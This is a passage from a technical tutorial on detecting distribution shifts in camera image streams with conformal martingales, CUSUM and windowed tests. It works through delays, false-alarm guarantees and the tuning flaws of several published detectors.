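where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since the p-values of exchangeable images are uniform, $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ behaves exactly like an ordinary Gaussian score. The conformal wealth on quiet images therefore has the same distribution as the likelihood ratio in classical CUSUM, even if the real scores are nothing like Gaussian.

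A designer can then reuse the classical ARL formulas. With them, the log threshold for $\mu=0.5$ and a true ARL of 10,000 drops from 9.21 to 6.55, as it did for classical CUSUM.

Vovk and colleagues also describe the best bet without a Gaussian formula. They use the ROC curve, familiar from classifier evaluation, which here ranks images by likelihood ratio and plots the share of changed images flagged at each cutoff against the share of ordinary images flagged. The slope of this curve at $p$ is the factor by which the best bet multiplies the martingale's capital. For the failing lens, flagging all dark frames catches 50% of the changed images and 10% of the ordinary ones, so the slope is 5 up to $p=0.1$ and 5/9 beyond it.

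In one simulation, the researchers generated 1,000 zeros and ones with equal probability, then 1,000 with a 60% chance of a one. The likelihood ratio kept growing after the change, but the conformal wealth grew more and more slowly as the changed observations became normal in the ranking. They call this slowdown "decay" and regard it as inevitable for any test of exchangeability. Restarting cannot prevent it, but a long quiet period helps because it provides more ordinary images for comparison. Once the monitor restarts its bets, a late change can therefore be easier to detect than an early one.

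### When the bets are out of date

Restarting the count is enough when the gambler always makes the same bet. It can fail when the gambler spreads money over several bets, because dividing by the earlier wealth cancels the past loss but doesn't change how the money is split among the bets.

In an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the starting wealth is split equally between a bold bet that scores will rise and a milder bet that they will fall. The bold bet loses 0.041 per quiet image and the mild one 0.010, so after 1,000 quiet images the bold bet holds less than one part in ten trillion of the remaining wealth. If scores then rise, the bold bet needs about 340 changed images to catch up with the mild one, even when the comparison group contains no changed images. Until then, most of the money is on the wrong bet, and no choice of starting point for the ratio changes this.

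Conformal CUSUM can therefore have a delay proportional to the square root of its target ARL, $\gamma$. In the example, the change comes after $T=\sqrt\gamma$ images, which is 1,000 images for a target of one million, and the delay is at least proportional to $T$.

They give another example with a single bet, but it is less informative about restarting. The bet is that scores will rise, but the change only concentrates them near the middle without moving their average. The bet keeps losing money after the change, so it would be slow to detect the change, or fail altogether, even without a quiet period.

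The solution is to restart the whole mixture, with its original division of money, at every image. Let $M_{k,t}$ be the wealth at image $t$ of a mixture that started with 1 just before image $k$. The monitor adds these up with fixed weights:

$$W_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t} w_k\,M_{k,t}.$$

The weights determine the kind of guarantee. With every $w_k=1$, each start brings in a new unit of money, so the sum grows by one per quiet image. A threshold of $\gamma$ then gives an ARL of at least $\gamma$ and keeps the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ images at or below $m/\gamma$. If the weights add up to at most 1, the gambler divides a single unit of money among all future start times. No new money comes in, so Ville's inequality applies, and a threshold of $1/\alpha$ keeps the PFA at or below $\alpha$.

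To detect late shifts, the weights have to shrink slowly, but they still have to sum to 1. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use

$$w_k=\frac{1}{\ln(e+k-1)}-\frac{1}{\ln(e+k)}.$$

Each negative term cancels the positive term of the next weight, which leaves a total of $1/\ln e=1$. The gambler who starts right after the shift has $w_{T+1}$ to invest, roughly $1/(T\ln^2T)$, and must turn it into $1/\alpha$. The log-wealth needed is therefore about

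$$\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln T+2\ln\ln T.$$

The next table compares the delays, in frames, when every frame after the shift has $p=0.05$. The first three monitors have a PFA of at most 1%, and conformal CUSUM has a guaranteed ARL of one day. All except the mixture use the bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$.

| Quiet period | Power bet, no restarts | Mixture of power bets, no restarts | Power bet, weighted restarts | Conformal CUSUM |
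|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| 1,000 frames | 246 | 65 | 20 | 18 |
| One hour | 17,300 | 590 | 26 | 18 |
| One day | 415,000 | 3,080 | 31 | 18 |

Weighted restarts cost two frames if the shift comes immediately and save almost six hours if it comes after a day. They are also cheap for a single fixed bet $f$, because the sum follows a recursion like that of Shiryaev–Roberts:

$$W_t=(W_{t-1}+w_t)\,f(p_t).$$

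A mixture of five fixed bets needs five such numbers per frame, however long the stream has run.

### Why some dependence on T remains

With PFA control, the delay in the table still grows slowly as the quiet period gets longer. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, even for a monitor that knows both distributions exactly.

Their argument cuts the stretch between images $t$ and $2t$ into windows of $d$ images each. On a quiet stream, the first alarm can fall in only one window, so the chances of a false alarm in the separate windows add up to at most $\alpha$. With about $t/d$ windows, at least one of them has a chance of no more than $\alpha d/t$. Suppose that a change comes right at the start of this window and that the monitor should detect it there with probability $q$. Only the $d$ images in the window tell the changed stream from the quiet one, so they must carry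 enough evidence to raise the chance of an alarm from $\alpha d/t$ to $q$. This gives approximately

$$d\cdot\mathrm{KL}\;\ge\;q\,\ln\frac{t}{\alpha d}-\ln 2.$$

The required window thus grows with the logarithm of $t$. A day of video contains about 34,600 windows of 50 frames, so with a PFA of 1%, at least one of them has a false-alarm chance of at most 3 in 10 million. The argument does not apply to a monitor with an ARL target, because its false-alarm chances may add up to one.

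Bhattacharyya and Ramdas determine the exact leading term of the shortest achievable delay. Under PFA control, this delay is close to $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ for large $T$. Under ARL control, it is close to $\ln\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$, the same as when both distributions are known. They also construct monitors that reach both rates without knowing either distribution.

### What does "optimal" assume?

The images must be independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, which excludes ordinary video. The KL divergence between the two distributions must be positive and finite.

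The change must also come late. If $T$ stays fixed, only $T$ images come from the old distribution, and no monitor with a PFA guarantee for every distribution is certain to detect every change, however long it runs. The theorem therefore takes $N$ to infinity and considers change times between some fixed fraction of $N$ and $N$ itself, so $T$ also grows without limit. For the ARL result, the change must come much later than $\ln\gamma$ images and much earlier than $\gamma$, and the comparison covers only monitors that also limit early false alarms to $m/\gamma$.

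"Optimal" refers only to the leading term, and the other terms can be large. For the failing lens after a quiet day, $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ is 28 frames. Adding $2\ln\ln T$ and $\ln(1/\alpha)$ to the numerator, for a PFA of 1%, raises the total to about 48 frames.

The delay also depends on the score. To reach the KL divergence between the image distributions, the theorem uses a score that loses no information because it gives every possible image a different number. Such a score exists, but it would put the images in an order that looks almost random, so the monitor has to estimate which ranks have become more common. It divides the stream into short blocks, makes a histogram of the ranks in each block, and uses it to reorder the ranks in the next block so that the most common ones come last. The gambler then only needs to bet on high ranks. The reordering uses only earlier ranks, not the images,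 so the p-values stay independent and uniform as long as the distribution doesn't change.

This learning step would have no effect on any real stream. The formula for the number of histogram bins gives a second bin only when $\ln T$ (or $\ln\gamma$ under ARL control) reaches about 256, which corresponds to more than $10^{111}$ images. With a single bin, the histogram is flat and the ranks keep their original order, so the monitor bets only that the original score has risen and has no winning bet if it falls. As specified, the monitor also updates every bet for every start time, which would require about 2.6 billion updates for a single frame after an hour of video. The theorem shows what is possible in the limit, but its construction is not a practical monitor.

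Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulations used a simpler version with a fixed score and a single, very bold power bet, $\varepsilon=0.15$. Gaussian scores rose by 1.2 standard deviations after $T$ observations, and each run continued for another $5T$ observations. Each value of $T$ had 50 runs, with a PFA target of 5%.

| $T$ | Detected without restarts | Detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
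|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | not detected |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

The contrast is unusually large because of the bet, which loses about 1.05 in log-wealth per quiet observation and gains about 0.28 per changed one. Without restarts, it would take about 3.7 changed observations to make up for each quiet one, even if no changed observations entered the comparison group. A more cautious bet would have done much better without restarts.

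Restarting helped little when the change came early. After only 250 ordinary observations, changed ones soon make up a sizeable part of the comparison group and stop ranking as very strange, and a bet this bold wins only while they rank that way. The restarted monitor raised only one false alarm in 1,000 runs of 2,000 observations without a change.

### A market with three assets

Liu and colleagues apply restarts to the conditional method of Shaer and colleagues, which keeps the reference set fixed and lowers the payoff of every bet to account for sampling error in that set. The method adjusts its stake with the online Newton step, an online learning rule designed to match the best constant stake in hindsight. That is a poor target when the shift comes late, because the best stake before the shift is zero.

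A constant stake provably leads to a delay that grows in proportion to $T$, the number of quiet images before the shift. With 1,000 reference images that happen to represent the ordinary scores accurately, and a shift of half a standard deviation, the expected delay is at least $0.43T$. After 8,000 quiet images, that is at least about 3,400 images.

Their alternative treats betting as investment. Let $u$ again be the share of reference scores at or below the new score and $\epsilon$ the width of the confidence band. The gambler can hold three assets, which multiply the money placed in them by

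$$\text{cash: }1,\qquad \text{up: }1+\kappa\big(u-\tfrac12-\epsilon\big),\qquad \text{down: }1+\kappa\big(\tfrac12-u-\epsilon\big).$$

With 1,000 reference images, an image stranger than 80% of them multiplies money in the up asset by 1.47 and money in the down asset by 0.37. Staking 0.5 on high scores is the same as keeping half the wealth in cash and half in the up asset. This image then multiplies total wealth by $0.5+0.5\times1.47=1.24$, as it does with the original taxed bet.

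In this form, the gambler can use Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, an investment method from 1991. It divides the money among all fixed mixes of the three assets and lets each share grow or shrink. After $m$ images, its wealth is at least $1/(2m+1)$ of the best fixed mix's wealth, whatever the images were. After 50 images, its log-wealth is therefore at most $\ln 101 \approx 4.6$ lower. The method has no learning rate or other setting to tune.

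A portfolio that holds both the up and down assets is taxed on both, even though their bets partly cancel. The monitor therefore uses the portfolio only to choose a net stake, then calculates its wealth by applying the original taxed bet to that stake. This wealth is never lower than the portfolio's, and in simulations the alarm came a median of three observations earlier.

A new universal portfolio starts at every image. The starting money for image $s$ is

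$$\pi_s=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+1)}-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+2)},$$

which shrinks at nearly the same rate as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's weights. Until its start, each portfolio's money stays in cash, where it loses nothing. After a quiet hour at 20 frames a second, 6.2% of the original wealth is still waiting for later starts, and after a day 4.8%. Because all the shares add up to one, the PFA stays at or below $\alpha$ for every reference set whose confidence band holds.

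Not knowing the change time reduces log-wealth by about $\ln T+2\ln\ln T$. Liu and colleagues use this to derive a bound on the average delay, but its constants are too large for planning. For a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 quiet scores, with 1,000 reference scores, the bound is about 15,700 observations, while the measured average delay was 56.

In the same simulation, the restarted method's median delay rose from 22 observations for an immediate shift to 54 after 4,000 quiet observations, while the original conditional method's rose from 24 to 216. The delays grew because the online Newton step had cut its stake to near zero during the quiet period and was slow to raise it again. Lost wealth was not the cause, since both methods had a median log-wealth between −1 and 0 when the shift came.

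Computation limits how long the restarted method can run. Liu and colleagues found a faster algorithm that processes 12,000 observations in 43 seconds instead of 242, but it needs 7.8 GiB of memory. They estimate that a machine with 32 GiB could handle about 20,000 observations, or 17 minutes of video at 20 frames a second. For a longer stream, a designer could replace the continuous range of portfolios with a small grid of fixed stakes and update each with the one-number recursion. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee but loses some ability to adapt.

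### Corrupted photographs after a clean stretch

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs. They put up to 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones, whereas Shaer and colleagues started the corruption immediately. The score was again a classifier's entropy, and all the corrupted images had the highest severity. For each combination of reference size and shift time, they did 150 runs, using ten random orders for each of 15 corruptions. Each run continued for 2,000 images after the shift. The target PFA was 5%.

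The older methods were the original conditional method and a standard martingale with a growing reference set. Neither placed bets on about the first 50 images, a warm-up period that Shaer and colleagues chose. The table gives median delays with 1,000 reference images.

| Clean images before the shift | Restarted portfolio | Conditional method | Growing reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
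| 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

The large difference in the first row comes almost entirely from the warm-up, which used corrupted images. Counted from the end of the warm-up, the conditional method was about as fast as the restarted portfolio. The portfolio's larger maximum stake is therefore unlikely to explain its lead in the last row, where the warm-up used clean images and added no delay.

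Digital corruptions, such as compression artefacts, were the hardest for every method to detect. After 8,000 clean images, the restarted portfolio took a median of 130.5 images to detect them, compared with 31 for weather effects. The conditional method took 425.5 images for digital corruptions and 165 for weather effects.

With only 125 clean images before the shift, at least one of the older methods detected it sooner than the restarted portfolio at every reference size. With 1,000 reference images, for instance, the conditional method needed 28 images and the restarted portfolio 33. The warm-up covered much of this short clean stretch, so the older methods' wealth and stakes had little time to shrink. The restarted portfolio had the shortest overall median delay when there were at least 250 reference images and at least 250 clean images before the shift.

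The standard martingale kept its advantage longer when the reference set was small. With 100 reference images, it had the shortest median delay after clean stretches of 125 to 1,000 images (80.5 images against 90.5 for the restarted portfolio at 1,000). The clean images kept enlarging its comparison group, while the restarted portfolio was still held back by its reference set of 100. After 8,000 clean images, the restarted portfolio was faster overall, with a median delay of 114.5 images against 250.5. But for digital corruptions it needed 1,064.5 images, compared with 383.5 for the standard martingale. It also missed 8% of all shifts within the 2,000 images, while the standard martingale missed almost none.

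Many of those misses involved changes in brightness, which raised the classifier's entropy by less than the confidence band allows for. Restarting cannot help in these cases, because the same allowance applies to every new portfolio. An operator with only 100 reference images and a long clean stream would do better to enlarge the reference set first, provided someone can confirm that the added images are still ordinary.

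## How do window length and threshold set the delay and the false alarms in practice?

Another way to keep a long quiet period from delaying an alarm is to compute the monitor's statistic from only the last $w$ scores, where $w$ is the window length. The drawback is that somebody has to choose $w$.

### A moving average

Suppose that ordinary scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a shift raises the mean by $d$. The monitor adds up the last $w$ scores, divides by $\sqrt w$ to give the total a standard deviation of 1, and raises an alarm when the result reaches $b$. Once $k$ changed frames have entered the window, the result averages $kd/\sqrt w$. It therefore reaches the threshold after about

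$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{b\sqrt w}{d}$$

frames, provided that the window can hold that many. If $d\sqrt w$ is below $b$, even a window full of changed frames falls short on average, and the monitor mostly misses the shift.

With a shift of $d=0.5$ and a threshold of $b=4$, the statistic for a full window of 16 frames averages only 2, so it mostly misses the shift. With a window of 64, the average just reaches 4 once the window is full of changed frames, after about 64 frames. A window of 256 needs about 128 changed frames to reach the same average, because the sum of 256 scores is noisier.

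For the false alarms there is a standard approximation, where $\varphi$ is the normal density:

$$\mathrm{ARL}\approx\frac{w}{b\,\varphi(b)}\;e^{\,0.583\,b\sqrt{2/w}}.$$

The next table applies both formulas with $b=4$. The last column shows a CUSUM monitor built for a shift of 0.5, with its threshold ($h=9.44$) chosen to match the ARL of the 64-frame window. Delays and ARLs are in frames.

| True shift | $w=16$ | $w=64$ | $w=256$ | CUSUM |
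|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | mostly missed | mostly missed | 256 | 402 |
| 0.5 | mostly missed | 64 | 128 | 72 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 26 |
| None (ARL) | 68,000 | 181,000 | 588,000 | 181,000 |

Longer windows produce fewer false alarms at the same threshold because neighbouring windows share nearly all their frames and so tend to cross the threshold together.

The 16-frame window mostly misses a shift of 0.5 only if the shift must be detected by a deadline. On a stream that keeps running, a chance run of high scores would eventually push the window over the threshold, but that takes roughly 200 frames.

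With exactly the right window, a moving average is about as fast as CUSUM. For a large target $\gamma$, the threshold $b$ has to be about $\sqrt{2\ln\gamma}$, so the shortest window that works is $(b/d)^2\approx 2\ln\gamma/d^2$. That equals $\ln\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$, the approximate minimum delay for any detector. But the right window depends on the shift size $d$. CUSUM has no fixed window because it sums from the last reset. It still needs a guess at the shift, but a wrong guess usually just delays detection, whereas a moving average with too short a window misses the shift.

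A designer who prefers windows can run several at once. With windows of 16, 64 and 256, raising the threshold from 4 to about 4.34 keeps the combined ARL near 181,000.

### A window that estimates the shift

Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, use a window for a different purpose, to estimate the size of the shift. Their adaptive CUSUM computes this estimate from the last $w$ observations but can accumulate evidence for as long as necessary.

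For Gaussian scores, the trade-off is easy to work out. An estimate from $w$ changed scores has a variance of $1/w$, which lowers the average increment from $d^2/2$ to $d^2/2-1/(2w)$. A short window therefore wastes evidence on every frame. A long one wastes it at the start, because the estimate is too low until changed scores fill the window, at a cost of about $d^2w/6$ in total. Together,

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{h+d^2w/6}{d^2/2-1/(2w)}.$$

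With $d=0.5$ and $h=9.21$, this gives a delay of about 153 frames for $w=8$, 105 for $w=16$, 96 for $w=32$ and 101 for $w=64$. Knowing the shift in advance would reduce the delay to 74 frames. The delay changes little between $w=16$ and $w=64$, but it rises much more for shorter windows.

Xie and colleagues prove that the procedure is asymptotically optimal if the window length $w$ grows with the target ARL but more slowly than the logarithm of the ARL. The generalized likelihood ratio procedure, which searches over shift sizes and change times, needs a window at least as long as the delay. Xie and colleagues also describe a version that runs several window lengths in parallel, for designers who cannot work out the best length.

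### Two monitors for an emergency brake

Real image scores are not Gaussian, and early systems set their windows and thresholds by trial, as Cai and Koutsoukos did for the two detectors in their simulated braking system. Both detectors rank scores against 2,040 reference frames and bet on the p-values with the mixture of power bets, but they use the number $N$ differently.

The first detector uses the variational autoencoder. For each frame, the encoder produces a range of possible codes, described by a Gaussian distribution. The detector draws $N$ codes from it, rebuilds the frame from each, and turns the $N$ reconstruction errors into $N$ p-values. The martingale for frame $t$ is

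$$M_t=\int_0^1\prod_{k=1}^{N}\varepsilon\,p_{t,k}^{\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon .$$

It starts again from 1 at every frame, so $N$ counts repeated looks at a single frame. The memory comes from a CUSUM on the logarithm,

$$S_t=\max\,(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln M_{t-1}-\delta),$$

with an allowance $\delta$ and an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ (here a number, not the alarm time).

The second detector uses a one-class network called deep support vector data description (SVDD). Training pulls ordinary images towards one point in feature space, and an image's score is its squared distance from that point. Each frame has only one p-value, so the detector multiplies the bets over the last $N$ frames, which makes $N$ a window length here. The detector doesn't use CUSUM and raises an alarm when $\ln M_t$ exceeds $\tau$.

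Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 runs. CARLA's rain setting goes from 0 to 100, and the training images covered 0 to 20. Each run started between 0 and 10, and from about the first second the rain increased by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame until about the fifth. It stayed within the training range in 108 runs and went past 20 in the other 92. The delay counts frames from the moment the rain passed 20. These are the results for the autoencoder:

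| Draws $N$ | Allowance $\delta$ | Threshold $\tau$ | False alarms (108 runs) | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |

Neither detector missed a rainy run at any setting. At their starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h, the cars travel about 24 metres during an 18-frame delay.

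Drawing more codes hardly changed the delay. Twenty reconstructions of one frame contain little more information than five, since they all come from the same image. The median computation time per frame rose from 19 milliseconds for $N=5$ to 37 for $N=10$ and 75 for $N=20$, while a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. Cai and Koutsoukos describe the detection times as much smaller than the sampling time, which is wrong for $N=20$, where the detector would have fallen further behind with every frame on that computer.

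The one-class detector took about 2 milliseconds at every window length. The last column of its table, calculated from the formula for $M_t$, gives the p-value that every frame in a full window would need for the martingale to reach the threshold.

| Window $N$ | Threshold $\tau$ | False alarms (108 runs) | Average delay (frames) | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.12 | 0.013 |
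| 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.85 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.38 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.78 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.02 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.29 | 0.047 |

### Why was the longest window the fastest?

The 20-frame window detected the rain sooner than the shorter windows, which were probably too short for such a small shift. Rain that has just passed the edge of the training range differs little from the training data. The moving-average formula's result that a longer window is slower applies only when both windows are long enough for the shift.

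As the last column shows, a five-frame window at $\tau=9$ needs p-values around 0.010, so it can't trigger an alarm until the rain is heavy enough to make frames that strange. A 20-frame window at $\tau=17$ needs only 0.047, which lighter rain can produce. Evidence can also start to build up in the longer window before the rain passes 20, because frames near the edge of the training range may already rank as somewhat strange.

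The order should reverse for a sudden and severe change. Suppose every changed frame has a p-value of 1/2,040, the smallest possible value above zero, and the other frames in the window are ordinary. By the same formula, the five-frame window at $\tau=9$ reaches its threshold after three changed frames, the ten-frame window at $\tau=14$ after five, and the 20-frame window at $\tau=17$ after seven. The simulation contained no changes of this kind, so its tables don't show that long windows are better in general.

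### What became of the formal guarantee?

If each $M_t$ in the autoencoder's detector were a fair bet, a CUSUM threshold of 42 would guarantee an ARL of at least $e^{42}$ frames, or nearly three billion years of video. But the detector raised false alarms in two of the 108 quiet runs. At seven seconds a run, all 108 probably add up to only about 15,000 frames.

The repeated draws explain most of this gap. Suppose an ordinary frame ranks among the strangest 5%, as one in 20 does, and all ten reconstructions have a p-value of 0.05. The martingale is calculated as if these p-values were independent, so it jumps from 1 to about 2,100. Its logarithm is 7.7, so even after an allowance of 6 is subtracted, a single ordinary frame adds 1.7. The 2020 paper states that the p-values of the draws are independent and uniform. A longer version of the study, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical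 systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), corrects this and states that they are neither.

The one-class detector avoids repeated draws, but neighbouring frames resemble each other, so they are not independent. If they were, the chance that any one window exceeds $\tau$ would be at most $e^{-\tau}$. For $N=5$ and $\tau=8$, the expected number of false crossings in 15,000 frames would then be at most about five, and two runs had a false alarm. For $N=20$ and $\tau=16$, it would be at most about 0.002, yet one run had a false alarm. The effect of dependence between frames grows with window length.

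The 2022 version uses a ten-frame window because the autocorrelation of the scores fell below 0.1, on average, at time scales longer than nine frames. This is a sensible way to measure how long frames stay alike, but a ten-frame window still multiplies the bets on adjacent frames, so the choice does not restore the guarantee.

The p-value formula returns exactly zero for a frame stranger than every frame in the reference set, and the power betting function is infinite at zero. One such frame would trigger an alarm unless the program sets a minimum p-value. The usual remedy is to add 1 to both the count and the size of the reference set. The 2022 version recommends shuffling the frames before splitting them into a training set and a reference set. This can put neighbouring frames from one drive in both sets, which is almost as bad as putting training images in the reference set.

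The allowance and threshold are therefore tuning settings that do not correspond to any probability, and their values do not carry over from one system to another. For $N=10$, the braking experiments used an allowance of 6 or 10, and a second experiment with a self-driving controller used 1. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) used an allowance of 4 with a different autoencoder on the same braking task.

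### How good is the evidence from 108 quiet runs?

Zero false alarms in 108 short runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because Cai and Koutsoukos most likely chose $\tau$ and $\delta$ using the same runs they report as results. The 2020 paper describes one set of 200 runs and mentions no separate set for tuning. They chose the settings with what they call a simple search, aiming for an average delay below 25 frames, and the 2022 version adds the aim of fewer than two false alarms.

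The 2.7% bound may not hold, because the search covered combinations of two settings and also selected for short delays. If the search had only raised one threshold until the last false alarm disappeared, the bound would hold, and the expected rate on new runs would be up to 1 in 109. At seven seconds a run, that is up to almost five false alarms an hour. The data came from a simulator, so a new set of runs could easily have shown how much the search made the detectors look better than they are.

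The tables also have no column for an alarm that comes too early in a rainy run, for example when the rain setting is 17. Such an alarm is false by the paper's definition, but the false-alarm column covers only the 108 runs in which the rain setting stayed below 20.

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite another weakness of scores based on reconstruction error: they are less robust for images at the edge of the training distribution. The delay in the rain experiment is counted from that edge, and no choice of window can make up for a score that hardly changes there.

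### A moving window against a sequential test

The braking study did not compare its detectors with a procedure designed for repeated testing. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) made such a comparison in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, using streams of photographs that change from one category to another, such as animals to plants. The images arrived in 120 batches of 16. For each batch, they averaged the features in the classifier's last layer before the output and gave the monitors only the distance between this average and that of the training images.

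The moving-window monitor kept the last 40 distances and compared the older 20 with the newer 20, using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above the other. It repeated the test at every batch and raised an alarm whenever the result was significant at the 5% level. The sequential monitor, a change-point model, tried every split of the whole history and compared the largest difference between the two parts with a threshold that rises over time to keep the chance of a false alarm constant at each step.

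The new category began at batch 60, either all at once or growing steadily to 100% by batch 80. Each row of the table averages or adds up results from 15 pairs of categories. Delays are in batches and include the batch with the alarm.

| Change and distance measure | Delay, moving window | Delay, sequential | False alarms, moving window | False alarms, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, KL | 5.7 | 6.9 | 43 | 0 |
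| Sudden, cosine | 5.7 | 7.0 | 37 | 0 |
| Steady, KL | 14.3 | 19.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Steady, cosine | 12.6 | 18.1 | 32 | 0 |

The moving window is faster by about one batch on sudden changes and by more than five on steady ones, but some of this lead probably comes from false alarms. When a sudden change puts $k$ new batches into the newer half of the window, all with distances larger than before, the Mann–Whitney statistic rises by about $0.27k$ standard deviations. An alarm requires a rise of 1.96, so a typical detection takes seven or eight batches. Yet several recorded delays were a single batch, even for steady changes, where the first mixed batch contained less than one new image on average. Those were probably false alarms that happened to come just after the change and were therefore counted as correct.

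Each stream had 20 full windows before the change, so testing each one at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm per stream, or 60 across all 60 streams. There were 118, concentrated in 26 of the streams.

Ackerman and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of 100 Gaussian numbers whose mean never changes. Testing at the 5% level after every number from the 20th onwards gave at least one false alarm in 23% of the sequences. Those sequences had about 18 significant results each, because consecutive tests use nearly the same data and so give nearly the same result. Lowering the significance level to 0.1% reduced the share of sequences with a false alarm to 0.7%.

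To weigh delay against false alarms, the comparison adds a penalty for each false alarm to one that grows with the delay. When the two penalties had the same maximum, the sequential monitor did better on average in all four rows. The moving window did better only when false alarms carried almost no penalty.

The sequential monitor raised no false alarms in any of the 60 streams during the 35 batches between the warm-up and the change. If the streams count as separate evidence, this establishes only that the ARL is above roughly 700 batches. The published outline of the algorithm sets a constant false-alarm chance of $\alpha = 0.05$ per batch, which means an ARL of $1/\alpha = 20$ batches. At that setting, only 17% of streams would have had no false alarm in 35 batches, so the experiments presumably used a stricter value. The paper says that a false-alarm rate as low as one in 5,000 observations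 may be needed before anyone can trust an alarm.

### Fixing the longest acceptable delay

In *Wheels Coating Process Monitoring in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2017), Tout, Retraint and Cogranne describe a camera that photographs every car wheel after painting. If a spray nozzle clogs, every following wheel has too little paint, so a late alarm can be useless. Tout et al. therefore set a limit on the chance of a false alarm over a fixed run of wheels (typically a day's worth) and a maximum number $M$ of defective wheels before the alarm.

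The score is the average brightness of a patch of the image. It also drifts slowly for harmless reasons, such as lighting and the position of the wheel. The monitor fits a smooth curve to the last 150 scores and subtracts it, then checks whether the last $M$ scores have all moved away from the curve together. The 150-score window has to be much longer than $M$, so that the curve doesn't bend to follow the defect, but short enough for a simple curve to fit. Tout and colleagues chose 150 after simulations on 500,000 wheels without defects.

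On a real fault at wheel 2,434, the monitor with $M=1$ and a threshold of 3.6 raised its alarm on the first defective wheel. This was lucky, because the fault moved the score by 2.5 standard deviations, and by the paper's formulas a shift of that size has only about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold on the first wheel. The same threshold has about a 40% chance of a false alarm in 5,000 wheels, the run length in the paper's simulations.

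Suppose that the factory allows a 1% chance of a false alarm in 5,000 wheels. The formulas then give these chances of crossing the threshold when exactly $M$ defective wheels have passed:

| Defective wheels allowed, $M$ | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 58% |

Tout and colleagues show the same trade-off in simulation for these three values. The limits on false alarms and delay together determine which faults the monitor can catch reliably. Here it cannot reliably catch a fault of 2.5 standard deviations, even with five wheels. Waiting much longer does not help, because the fitted curve gradually absorbs the defect.

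### From a false-alarm budget to settings

An operator can manage these trade-offs by starting with the false alarm budget. For example, a roadside camera might record 20 frames a second, with a budget of one false alarm a week and a ten-second deadline for detecting a shift. The target ARL is then 12.1 million frames, which has a natural logarithm of 16.3, and the deadline is 200 frames.

Before any tuning, it is worth checking that the two requirements are compatible. For independent Gaussian scores, the shortest delay is roughly $2\ln\gamma/d^2$, so the smallest shift that the monitor can be expected to detect in time is

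$$d\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\times16.3}{200}}\approx0.4$$

standard deviations. If smaller shifts matter, the operator has to relax the budget or the deadline, or find a better score.

The operator next divides the data by whole drives or days, never by frames, into separate shares for training the scorer, the reference set, tuning and the final test. For a CUSUM, the operator then sets the allowance for the smallest shift that matters and starts with a threshold of $h=\ln\gamma=16.3$. For a moving average, the window has to be at least $(b/d)^2$ frames long, and several windows are safer than one.

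For a martingale with a PFA budget of $\alpha$, the starting threshold is $1/\alpha$. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) present nonconform, a software package that offers this threshold along with CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts alarms. Their code example uses p-values from a fixed reference set and a threshold of 100, meant to keep the PFA at or below 1%. Copying the example does not guarantee that bound, however, because they warn elsewhere that it requires bets that are fair given the past, and they describe their own fixed-reference results as illustrative.

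The starting values assume independent frames, so the operator has to correct them using quiet video. It is impractical to wait for false alarms that come once a week, but the operator can count them at lower thresholds and extrapolate. Suppose that 50 hours of quiet video contain 600 false alarms at a threshold of 8 and 200 at a threshold of 10. Raising the threshold by two units then cuts false alarms by a factor of three, compared with about seven if frames were independent. At a threshold of 10, false alarms are 15 minutes apart on average, and a gap of one week is 672 times as long. If the trend continues, reaching that gap requires raising the threshold by another 11.9 units, to about 21.9.

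At that threshold, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 267 frames to detect by Siegmund's formula. This misses the deadline, and correlation between frames would lengthen the delay further. The operator has to either accept detecting only shifts of about 0.47 standard deviations or larger, or change the budget. The extrapolation can also fail if rare events, such as a snowplough parked in view, cause false alarms that never appeared in the 50 hours.

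The operator also needs to measure delays, and can do this by adding fog, blur or rain to held-out drives at many different times, including after long quiet stretches. The operator can record how often the alarm misses the deadline as well as the average delay, since the average can look acceptable even when one shift in ten goes undetected for a minute.

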